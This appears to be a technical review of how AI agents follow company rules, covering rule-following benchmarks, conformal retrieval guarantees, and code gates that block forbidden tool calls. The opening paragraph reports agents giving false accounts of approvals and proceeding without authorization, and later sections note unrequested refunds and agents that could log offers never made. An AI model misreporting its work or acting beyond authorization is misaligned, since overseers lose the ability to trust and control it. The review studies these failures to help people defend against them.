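The false reports don't all have the same cause. Claude Opus 4.8 had wrongly concluded that the controller had approved the expense, so its report matched its reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no such basis, since it never opened the lab file. In the termination case, GPT-5.5 had looked for the authorization and found none. Asking the agent to double-check might help with a mistake like Claude's, but seems less promising when the agent has already seen the problem and proceeded anyway.

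The record of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's summary. It would show that nobody opened the lab file and which user posted the approval. A bank that audits its agent should therefore start with this record and the state of the accounts, then check the summary against them.

### What all-or-nothing grading shows

A strict score can understate how well an agent follows individual rules. If an agent met each of 13 criteria 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all 13 in only 51% of runs, which is about the current best score on HANDBOOK.md. So a 52% pass rate doesn't mean that the agent breaks half of the rules it reads.

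Panavas and colleagues also report a near-miss score, which allows one failed criterion per run. Claude Opus 4.8's score rises from 21.9% to about 46% under this looser standard, while GPT-5.5's rises from 21.5% to only about 32%. With 13 independent criteria, a strict score of 22% would imply a near-miss score of about 57%. Both models fall below that, so failed criteria tend to occur together in the same run, especially for GPT-5.5. In the termination case, for example, a single wrong decision to go ahead can fail the criteria on the ticket, the employee's access, the final pay and the staff list.

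A near miss can still be harmful, because the one failed criterion might be a missing spreadsheet column or an unauthorized payment. Panavas and colleagues say the failed criterion is frequently a control, such as an approval or a hold, and argue that a company can't accept one violated control per task. They are right about controls, but the score treats all criteria alike. Averaging over criteria would also be misleading, because more than a quarter of them forbid something, and an agent that did nothing would meet nearly all of those.

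Shi and colleagues' measure of partial success has the same problem. It is the share of expected actions that the agent took, so an agent that should have opened three credit cards but opened only one scores one third. The measure ignores actions that the agent should not have taken, and the researchers acknowledge that a single missed action can be a serious failure.

Strict scores can also make an agent look better than it is, since a run can pass by luck or because the customer never tested the rule. A company's overall violation rate depends on its mix of cases. The HANDBOOK.md tasks deliberately include expired documents and invalid approvals, which may be rare in everyday work, so the failure rate on these tasks doesn't predict the everyday failure rate. It is more informative about how an agent behaves when a rule matters.

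For a bank, the most useful figure would be how often the agent takes an action when a rule forbids it, measured separately for each serious rule. In the credit-limit example, this means testing the agent only on customers with a pending dispute and counting the increases. The bank would also want to know how its own employees do on the same cases before deciding whether the agent's rate is acceptable.

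### Writing procedures down in another form

Lim and colleagues tested whether agents do better on τ-Banking when they receive procedures in a different form. They compared a plain agent with one that had three "skill files" in its prompt, about 4,600 tokens of guidance on banking procedures, conversation and search. A third agent ran inside a state machine, a program that moves the agent through fixed phases (greeting, verification, planning, execution and so on) and offers only certain tools in each phase. They ran all three agents on the same five models, with either the gold documents or embedding search.

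The table counts cases where the plain and modified agents had different results on the same task. "Won" means only the modified agent passed.

| Change | Gold documents: won / lost | Embedding search: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 36 / 49 | 37 / 22 |
| State machine | 22 / 95 | 24 / 37 |

Across both settings, skill files made no overall difference, with 73 wins and 71 losses. They did better with search than with the gold documents. That difference is statistically significant, but the result in each setting alone is not. Lim and colleagues conclude that skill files substitute for information the agent lacks and add little when it already has the right documents.

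The gain with search may come partly from moving important rules into the prompt, whatever form they take. For example, the file on banking procedures includes the rule that a credit-limit increase is allowed only if there are no pending disputes, so an agent with this file has the rule in its context even if the search misses it. Moving rules into the prompt would still be useful to a bank, but a gain from doing so isn't evidence that skill files are a better way to write rules.

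Skill files also raised the share of database changes with the right details, by 1 to 11 points in all ten combinations of model and search setting. Lim and colleagues say this didn't raise the success rate because a typical task requires eight such changes and all of them have to be right, but that can't be the whole explanation. This share rose from 72% to 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the gold documents. If errors were independent, the model's chance of getting eight changes right would have roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%. Its actual success rate rose from 46% to 48%. The errors must be concentrated in certain tasks, where the skill files seem to have corrected some errors but not all.

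The state machine made four of the five models significantly worse with the gold documents. It also failed to ensure that the agent verified a customer's identity before changing anything, which was the one thing it was designed to guarantee. The program checked for verification only when it classified the agent as being in the execution phase, and it sometimes got the phase wrong. When the researchers attached the same check to the tool calls instead, none of 467 changes went through before verification, and the success rate was about the same as the plain agent's.

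Whether an agent verifies the customer before making a change needs to be measured separately from task completion. With the gold documents, the plain version of Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verifying the customer in 42% of tasks. Skill files reduced this to 16%, but task completion also fell from 25% to 16%, so a bank that looked only at completed tasks would have rejected the safer version. The violation rate also depends on the simulated customer. For Qwen3.5-Flash, it was 32% with one simulated customer and 10% with another.

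### Learning from corrections

An agent can also build its own rules from experience. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents on τ-Banking a memory that started empty and carried over from one attempt to the next. After each attempt, the agent wrote down a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version, the agent was told only whether it had passed. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In each of four rounds, the agents attempted all 97 tasks once.

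| Agent | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, ordinary search | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only pass or fail | 10.3% | not tested |
| Memory, with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

These are averages over the four rounds. By the last round, Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections completed 48 of the 97 tasks, compared with 26 in the first.

The agents met the same tasks each time, so the memory may work as an answer key. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system, reply that the stored rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large completed 28.9% of tasks with the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. This is weak evidence, because Mistral Large faced the same 97 tasks and an answer key would help it too. Their stronger point is that the simulated customer phrases things differently each time, so the agent must at least recognise the situation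 before applying the stored rule.

Claude Sonnet 5 still failed 49 tasks in the last round, although it had received the correct actions after each earlier failure. With corrections, Mistral Large passed only 65% of the tasks it had passed in the previous round. Some of these failures may come from the memory search and some from the agent not following the rule it found, but the success rates don't separate the two.

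In the first round, lessons from one task helped little with others. An agent near the end of that round had lessons from most of the other tasks in its memory, yet the agents with memory did about as well in that round as those without. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own decisive rule. If a bank's policies work the same way, the agent would have to make a mistake under each one and be corrected before its memory helped. Under the dispute policy, the agent would wrongly raise at least one limit, unless the bank let it practise on test accounts first.

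## Statistical guarantees for retrieval

Conformal prediction lets a bank with enough labelled past requests limit how often its search misses the passage a request needs. The bank can set the limit at 5% or any other rate, and the method works with any embedding model, even a bad one. The limit applies only on average, because no search can guarantee that it will find the dispute policy for a particular customer. It also depends on assumptions about the requests that are hard to satisfy when the passages are rules.

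### Setting a threshold from past cases

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, using image classification. For a rule store in which each request needs one passage, it works like this:

1. Collect n past requests and have annotators mark the passage that each one needed.
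2. Give each of these passages a nonconformity score, which is high when the passage matches its request badly. One minus the cosine similarity will do.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new request, return every chunk that scores at or below the threshold.

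The proof is short. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of the passage it needs is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among the old and new scores. The chance that it falls within the threshold is therefore

k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With 500 past requests and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 475.95, which rounds up to 476, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score. The new passage's score is at or below this threshold with probability 476/501, or just over 95%.

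A much stricter target needs more cases. With α = 0.001 and 500 requests, k = 501, but there is no 501st score, so the threshold is infinite and the system returns all 698 documents. A finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is 999 cases for α = 0.001. With exactly 999 cases, the threshold is the worst score.

Returning the whole store satisfies any guarantee, so the number of passages returned matters as much as the miss rate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the bank's system would then return a random 95% of the store, about 663 documents. Better scores shorten the list, but they don't make the remaining misses random. The 24 past cases beyond the 476th score will mostly involve rules, such as the dispute policy, that don't resemble the requests they govern.

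The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 500 requests the bank might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set and follows a beta distribution, here Beta(476, 25). It is usually between 93% and 97%, and nearly half of all sets give slightly less than 95%. To be 95% confident that its own rate is at least 95%, the bank would need to use the 484th score instead of the 476th.

### Requests that need several passages

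When a rule is split across several passages, scoring it by the best-matching one guarantees that the search returns at least one of them. Scoring it by the worst-matching one guarantees that the search returns all of them.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) compared the two versions on VitaminC, a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia passages that support or contradict them, with a target of 90%. The "at least one" version returned at least one supporting passage for 92.1% of claims, but every supporting passage for only 45.7%. The "all" version returned every supporting passage for 91.6% of claims, but the average number of passages returned rose from 3.3 to 8.3. A bank needs the "all" version, because retrieving a refund policy without its overdraft exception can lead to a wrong decision.

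A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average share of needed passages that the search misses. This guarantee is too weak for enforcing rules, because if every request needed 20 passages, a system could miss one every time and still meet a 5% limit.

### Missed passages and irrelevant passages

A conformal threshold of this kind limits how often the search omits a needed passage, but not how many irrelevant passages the search returns.

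Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, use such a threshold to filter search results before the model reads them. They split retrieved documents into snippets of 500 characters and limit how often the filter drops a relevant one. On two test collections, the filter met its target for keeping relevant snippets at every level from 60% to 95%. Keeping a fixed number of snippets was less reliable. On one collection, the top 30 included only 76% of the relevant snippets and the top 25 included 68%.

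According to the paper, the filter shrinks the context by a factor of two to three, but the reduction is smaller at strict settings. With a 95% target, the filter removed 22% of the text using embedding scores and 47% using relevance ratings from GPT-4o. Answer quality rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72 and 0.71 respectively. The guarantee covers only snippets that the search returned, so a dispute policy that the search never found would not count as a miss.

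Jenkins and Cardei's method also limits misses and returns separate sets of supporting and contradicting passages for each claim. This could suit a rule store, since a permission supports the claim "this customer may have a higher limit" and a prohibition contradicts it. With a 90% target, the method included a contradicting passage for 92.9% of the claims that had one, about the same as for supporting passages. On average, only 44.5% of the passages in a support set supported the claim.

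These results came from pools that already contained the evidence. In a small trial with live search, the system produced 194 claims, and the search found no supporting passage for 176 of them. That count overstates how often the search failed, because most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context. More worryingly, the system gave a verdict on all 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them, when it should have abstained.

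*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold from the scores of correct chunks, so its guarantee limits how often a correct chunk fails to pass. The paper describes this as a guarantee that a chunk above the threshold comes from the right source, but any number of wrong chunks can still pass.

The tests covered 13 sets of questions, using BM25, ten results per question and a 90% target. If the assumptions held, roughly 90% of questions should have had at least one chunk that passed. The table shows five of the sets and the share of answers that a judge model rated consistent with the facts.

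| Questions | At least one chunk passed | Consistent answers, no filter | Consistent answers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61% | 65% | 50% |
| FinQA (finance) | 76% | 60% | 50% |
| eManual (product manuals) | 83% | 78% | 69% |
| Natural Questions | 91% | 65% | 65% |
| ExpertQA | 94% | 53% | 60% |

On the financial questions, BM25 often failed to rank the right chunk in the top ten. The calibration used only correct chunks that the search had returned, so it left out the worst misses.

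A bank can avoid this by scoring the needed passage wherever it ranks, which is easy with 698 documents. If a reranker scores only the first 50 results, a needed passage outside them should get an infinite score. If more than about 5% of the past cases have infinite scores, the threshold for α = 0.05 is also infinite. The bank would then know that no cutoff on the reranker's scores can reach 95%, and that it has to improve the search that comes before the reranker.

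### Bounds on the answer

Two other methods apply to what the model writes. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, measure the average error R of a system's answers on N past cases and calculate an upper bound on the true average that holds with probability 1 − δ. Their bound is the smaller of two formulas. One of them is the largest b for which

N × h(R, b) ≤ ln(1/δ), where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

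The function h grows as the observed average a becomes less plausible given a true average of b. With 500 cases, an observed error of 5% and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 7.4%.

Kang and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer and counted the error as larger when the two shared fewer words in the same order. A bank couldn't use that measure, because "the limit may not be raised" differs from "the limit may be raised" by only one word. But the bound holds for any error measure between 0 and 1, so the bank could count an error whenever the agent broke a rule and get a bound on violations regardless of cause.

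Conformal factuality limits false statements by splitting an answer into separate claims, scoring each one and deleting those with low scores. With probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict settings often deleted so much that the answer was useless or empty, and an empty answer counts as true. They also assumed that the search always supplies enough material to answer the question. If the search misses the dispute policy, deleting claims can't add the missing statement that the limit must stay where it is.

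### Requests that differ from past ones

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past requests and the new one is equally likely. This holds for random draws from an unchanging stream of requests, but the requests a bank receives change over time.

Suppose the bank introduces a policy that governs 3% of next month's requests. None of the 500 past cases needed it, so the threshold may exclude it every time it applies. The overall miss rate could then rise from 5% to almost 8%. A new product has a similar effect, because customers start asking about things that no past request mentioned.

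Customers also choose their words. Someone who knows that a dispute blocks an increase will avoid mentioning it, and someone looking for a loophole can rephrase a request until the agent agrees. The customer keeps the wording that made the search or the agent fail, so that wording isn't a random draw.

The bank should also recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the chunks or the search instructions, since a new language model, for example, writes different search queries. Its engineers shouldn't use the calibration cases to tune the search, because the scores on those cases would then look better than the scores on future ones.

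In Jenkins and Cardei's experiments, retrieval with a threshold calibrated on one fact-checking dataset, FEVER, found supporting evidence for only 78% of claims in another, VitaminC, against a target of 90%. Even when the calibration and test claims both came from FEVER, coverage fell up to 12.7 percentage points short of the target, apparently because some groups of Wikipedia pages were harder than others.

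Some shifts are manageable. If the bank knows how its mix of requests has changed, it can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new mix. For gradual drift, Angelopoulos and Bates give the bound

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of past case i, and εᵢ measures how much the source of that case differs from today's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 500 equally weighted cases and a difference of 0.02 for each, the guarantee drops from 95% to 91%. Weighting recent cases more heavily can reduce this drop, but nobody knows the εᵢ in advance.

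C-RAG's bound also covers limited shifts. Kang and colleagues measure a shift by its Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and their bounds remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. If the only change were the arrival of requests unlike any in the past, a distance of 0.2 would mean that these made up about 8% of all requests. That tolerance is useful, but the bank has to assume a limit on future change, and it can't check the assumption until the change has happened.

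### Coverage for each rule

A guarantee that holds on average can fail completely for one rule. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but may be wrong for every patient under 25. Likewise, if the dispute policy governs 1% of the bank's requests, the search can miss it every time and still meet a 95% target.

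One remedy is to make the overall target much stricter. An overall miss rate of at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on any rule that governs at least 1% of requests, because a rule of that size that missed more than 5% of the time would exceed the overall limit by itself. Meeting this target takes at least 1,999 labelled cases and a threshold so loose that the search may return much of the store. Barber and colleagues prove, for numerical predictions, that no method can do much better if it has to protect every possible group of a given size without assumptions about the data.

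The bank has an easier problem because it can list its rules in advance. It can calculate a separate threshold for each rule from the past requests that needed that rule, and return the rule whenever its score is within that threshold. The dispute policy would get a loose threshold, and the other rules' thresholds would not change. The guarantee then holds separately for the requests that need each rule, which is what the bank wants.

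Finding enough labelled cases is difficult. For a target miss rate α, each rule needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. If each of the 698 documents counted as one rule, even the 5% target would take 13,262 labelled cases, and some rules may come up only a few times a year. Using the minimum number also gives an unstable result, because with 19 cases the threshold is the worst of the 19 scores. The true coverage would be below about 85% one time in 20.

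*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that a class with too few cases gets an infinite threshold. In a rule store, the system would therefore return a rule with too few cases on every request, much as if the rule were in the system prompt. This is sensible for a handful of serious, rarely used rules but would be impractical for hundreds.

As a compromise, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) groups classes with similar scores and calculates one threshold per group. On four image datasets with up to 1,000 classes, this usually gave better coverage for individual classes than existing methods. When the classes are rules, part of the original problem returns, because the guarantee is an average over the group and a rare rule contributes little to that average.

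### What the annotators marked

All of these rates depend on which passages someone marked as needed. An annotator who reads only the customer's message would mark the page on credit limits and overlook the dispute policy. Annotators who choose from the search results can also overlook needed passages, since they never see what the search missed. In both cases, the measured miss rate would be lower than the true one.

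Chakraborty and colleagues had a language model label the relevant snippets and manually reviewed a tenth of the data. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on consistent labels. Relying on these labels is reasonable for news and general research questions, but labels based only on the query and a snippet can't reflect a dispute on the account.

A bank could instead start from each rule and look for cases where it applied. For the dispute policy, a database query could list every customer who asked for a higher limit while a dispute was pending. This would produce labels that don't depend on the search. To keep the cases representative, the bank should use all these requests or a random sample, not just the ones that led to complaints.

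### Small rates over many requests

A low miss rate can still mean many misses. If rules govern 100,000 requests a year and the search misses 1% of the time, the bank should expect 1,000 misses a year.

Testing can't easily rule out such a rate. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a miss, the bank can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

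| Tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

(For 30 tests the table uses the exact solution, because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small.)

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of requests as real use. Three hundred paraphrases of one customer's message are closer to one test than to 300. The bound also covers only what the bank tested, so 300 successes spread over 100 rules are little evidence about any one rule.

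### Finding a rule and following it

Conformal coverage doesn't depend on how well a system uses the passages it finds. When Jenkins and Cardei replaced their scoring model with a weaker one, coverage stayed close to the 90% target, at 88%, but accuracy in judging whether the evidence supported the claim fell from 90% to 52%.

For a bank, the relevant figure is how often the agent both finds the rule and follows it. If the search finds the rule 99% of the time, and the agent follows it in 95% of the cases where it is found, the combined rate is

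0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

or about 94%. Over 100,000 governed requests, that comes to 1,000 misses and 4,950 cases where the agent had the rule but didn't follow it. Perfect search would raise the combined rate only to 95%.

Multiplying the two rates requires adherence to be measured on the requests where the search succeeded. A bank might instead measure adherence by giving the agent the right rule for every request, including those where the search would have missed it. The search failures and adherence failures could then fall on entirely different requests, which would lower the combined rate to 1 − 0.01 − 0.05, or 94%. That is only negligibly below the product, 94.05%. With 60% recall and 70% adherence, however, the product is 42% and the lower limit is 30%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises a similar issue for systems that pass queries from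 one model to another: guarantees for separate stages don't show how much each stage adds to the errors over all queries.

The combined rate is also not quite the compliance rate, because an agent that misses a rule may still refuse for another reason. These refusals make the agent look more compliant, but the bank can't rely on them.

### Where the bounds are useful

A conformal threshold is a better way to decide how many passages to return than a default of ten. It also allows a fair comparison between search engines. If two engines reach 95% coverage, but one returns 12 passages on average and the other returns 40, the first is better for the bank.

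The same calibration helps with monitoring. The bank could label 200 randomly chosen requests each month and count the misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, it would expect about 10 misses. A count of 17 or more would be a sign that the requests, the rules or the agent had changed enough to need a new threshold.

The acceptable miss rate depends on the rule. If the agent misses a rule about showing the currency next to an amount, the bank can easily correct the answer, so a 5% miss rate may be fine. A 1% miss rate on the dispute policy would let the agent wrongly raise some limits every year, and the bank would be choosing to accept those errors unless something outside the search blocked them.

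## Checks outside the model that do not depend on search

The bank's dispute policy restricts one action, raising a credit limit, and the agent can take that action only by calling a tool. The bank can therefore attach the rule to the tool. Software between the model and the tool looks up the rules for each call by the tool's name, reads the relevant facts from the bank's records, and allows or blocks the call. The customer's wording does not affect which rules the software finds.

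Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a check a gate and define it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate runs after the model proposes a call and before the call takes effect. It changes no records and uses no language model. If it rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason in place of a result. As a gate, the credit-limit rule might look like this:

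```
before set_credit_limit(customer, new_limit):
    if new_limit <= current_limit(customer):
        allow
    if the dispute lookup fails:
        reject: "Could not check for disputes."
    if the customer has a pending dispute:
        reject: "No increase while a dispute is pending."
    allow
```

An agent that never found the dispute policy and never looked at the customer's disputes still can't raise the limit. The rejection also puts the rule into the agent's context, so the agent can explain the refusal without another search.

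### When the guarantee holds

This gate stops customers from getting a higher limit during a dispute, whatever the model outputs, as long as every limit increase has to pass through it, the code matches the policy, and the records are accurate.

The agent may have more ways to raise the limit than the bank realises. It might use a general tool for editing accounts, or open a new card with a higher limit. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) distinguish enforced checks, which every action has to pass, from voluntary ones, which the agent is supposed to call but can skip. They warn that an agent able to run its own code could get around even an enforced check. The bank can block most of these workarounds by putting the rule in the account system itself, where it also applies to employees and other software. In the retail tasks that Reddy and colleagues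 tested, the tools already refused forbidden changes, and adding gates made little difference.

The records must be accurate at the moment of the change. If a customer disputes a payment by phone and an employee doesn't enter the dispute until the next day, the gate will allow an increase in the meantime. A dispute could also be recorded between the check and the change, so the database should perform both as one transaction.

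The bank also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, to avoid blocking legitimate requests because of a bug. Kaptein and colleagues think that blocking is the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee. Blocking seems right for credit limits, since a customer can wait an hour for an increase.

Unlike a conformal threshold, a gate has no miss rate to estimate. But if one of its conditions is wrong, the gate fails for a whole class of cases. If the code looks for disputes marked "pending" and overlooks those marked "awaiting merchant", every customer whose dispute has the second label can get an increase. This kind of error is serious, but it is easier to find and fix than a search error that misses the policy for one request in a hundred.

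### Why the check should be deterministic

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is the state that the organisation's agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. For the dispute rule it is always 0 or 1.

The agent's path matters because several permitted steps can add up to a violation. A limit of $500 per refund doesn't stop an agent from paying three refunds of $400 unless the check adds up the earlier ones. Ordinary access permissions depend only on who is acting and the type of action, not on the path. On this account, an instruction in the prompt isn't a policy function because it doesn't evaluate anything, though it does make violations less likely.

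They argue that the function has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise the same sequence of steps could be approved one day and refused the next, and an auditor couldn't reproduce a decision from the log. Determinism also lets the bank test the rule once and rely on the result.

 

The argument is persuasive for rules about recorded facts, but determinism doesn't guarantee that a check is correct. A check with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and comes partly from a company developing such a system.

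To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

This assumes that the violations are independent. Ten policies with a score of 0.1 each also produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would block. The paper acknowledges this problem. For hard limits, the bank can avoid it by using only scores of 0 and 1, so that an action goes through unless a specific rule forbids it.

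### A retrieved policy and a skipped step

An experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) shows what a check adds when search has already succeeded. It simulated a business customer who wants a refund after a service outage. Company policy requires the agent to verify what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. It may pay a refund of up to $500 only after the customer declines both offers.

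Six models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each ran five trials with each of three interfaces. One interface listed all the tools together, and another used a coordinator that delegated to specialist agents. The third was Skilder, the researchers' own product, in which an agent loads a role to get its tools. In one test, the customer turned down the extension and asked for a refund. The agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials with every interface, but they recorded the required offer of a credit in only 20 trials with the full tool list, 14 with the coordinator and 20 with Skilder. They may have made the offer in some of the other trials without recording it, since in a related test models sometimes described an offer but didn't call the tool that logs it.

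The next test ran long enough that a refund could become valid. In two extra setups, code blocked the refund tool until the ticket and both offers were recorded.

| Setup | Refund paid too early | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| One list of tools | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Specialist agents | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| One list, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
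| Skilder, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Zero violations in 30 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%. The result is more trustworthy because the code can't run the refund tool before the other steps, and the trials confirm that this block works. It stopped early refunds in 20 of the 60 enforced trials, and in 14 of those 20 the agents recovered from the rejection and completed a valid refund.

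The check relies on records that the agent creates, so an agent could log an offer it never made, and the experiment doesn't test for this. A bank could instead have the customer accept or decline each offer with a button, which would give the check a record that the agent can't write. The experiment also used a simulated version of Skilder, and the company that sells Skilder ran the test.

A limit in code doesn't ensure that the agent otherwise behaves well. In another test, a customer asked for $1,200, and the agent was supposed to escalate the request. With one list of tools, models paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder's $500 limit, no larger refund went through, but models paid an unrequested $500 in nine trials. Only one attempt exceeded the limit, so the low number of refunds was due more to the models' choices than to the block.

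### Gates and compiled guards on airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of observed failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

Four gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. They raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat test with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. Gates can raise the success rate because an agent blocked from making a forbidden cancellation can still complete the task correctly, whereas the cancellation itself would make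 the task fail immediately.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. A bank therefore needs to review what its gates block as well as what they let through. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a mode that only logs its verdicts before letting it block anything.

Writing gates by hand takes work, so several systems generate them from the policy document. ToolGuard (Zwerdling et al., 2025) compiles a policy into Python checks for each tool. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) compared ToolGuard with their own system, a language model that reviews each proposed change. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that agents completed in all four runs.

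| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | POLICYGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made all three agents better at refusing forbidden requests, but it also blocked legitimate ones. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 13 without a guard and 5 with ToolGuard. A bank may still find ToolGuard worthwhile for a few dangerous actions, but not for every tool.

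### Rules that turn on the conversation

Kang and colleagues attribute these wrong blocks to ToolGuard's lack of access to the conversation. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The booking call is identical whether or not the customer agreed, so a guard that receives only the call must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one.

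They also express this as a formula. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. If a guard sees only the call, the lowest average squared error it can achieve is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the uncertainty added by not seeing that history. If customers had agreed to exactly half of a set of otherwise identical bookings, the second term would be 1/4, and the guard's best option would be to assign every booking a probability of one half. The credit-limit gate has to read the bank's records for the same reason, because a call to raise a limit looks the same with and without a dispute.

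POLICYGUARD reads the whole conversation before any call that changes data. It compares the call with the policy and a checklist, then either passes it or explains what is missing. With all three agents, it led to a correct refusal in every run of the 24 tasks that required one. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version without the checklist, none of the 104 runs that required a change to the data succeeded. An independent reviewer also seems to help more than having the agent recheck its own calls. GPT-5.4 scored 46% with neither check, 50% when asked to recheck its own calls, and 58% with POLICYGUARD.

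The researchers count 43 requirements in the airline policy and conclude that a guard that sees only the call cannot enforce 29 of them. That figure overstates the need for a model, because by their own labels 10 of the 29 require only a lookup that a gate with database access can do, such as checking whether a passenger has already flown part of the trip. The other 19, or 44% of the total, depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes ToolGuard as able to use the conversation history, so the limitation may apply to the version tested and not to compiled guards in general.

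A model that judges other models has the usual weaknesses of a model. When a customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of tasks with correct refusals in all four runs fell from 24 to 21. In the retail and telecom parts of the benchmark, POLICYGUARD gained only one task out of 114 in each. The check also takes time. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of a similar verifier lengthened simulations by 74% on average. Training a model as a guard reduces violations but does not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that their trained guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt.

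A system can combine code with a model judge. Kaptein and colleagues treat a call to a judging model as a step in the agent's path, so a deterministic rule can require that step before the tool runs. The judge may still be wrong, but the agent can't skip the call. For the dispute rule, the bank should also run the gate and never let the judge override it.

### Small questions for the model, the rule in code

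*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), which is unrelated to the other system of that name, checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines. It turns each guideline into a logical formula made of simple statements. For example, one formula flags a contract if its definition of confidential information covers spoken disclosures without requiring written confirmation of them. A language model labels each statement true or false based on the contract's text, and ordinary software then evaluates the formula.

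The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 on 95 guidelines and five real contracts. Since most clauses comply, a system that never flagged anything would be 86.5% accurate. The table therefore gives the F1 score for violations, which is high only if a system finds most of the violations and most of its flags are correct.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best result with embedding search | 38.4 |
| Best result with paragraphs chosen by GPT-4.1 | 42.5 |
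| Best result with the whole contract in the prompt | 42.9 |
| PolicyGuard | 73.7 |

This test used search to find relevant paragraphs in the contract, and the model always had the guideline. Better search couldn't raise the score above that of a model with the full contract, so the difficulty lay in applying the guideline. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyGuard, because the researchers tested and repaired each of its rules on an example violation but did not prepare the other methods this way. A newer model also narrowed the gap. On a subset of 40 guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 with the raw guidelines, against 70.8 for PolicyGuard running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

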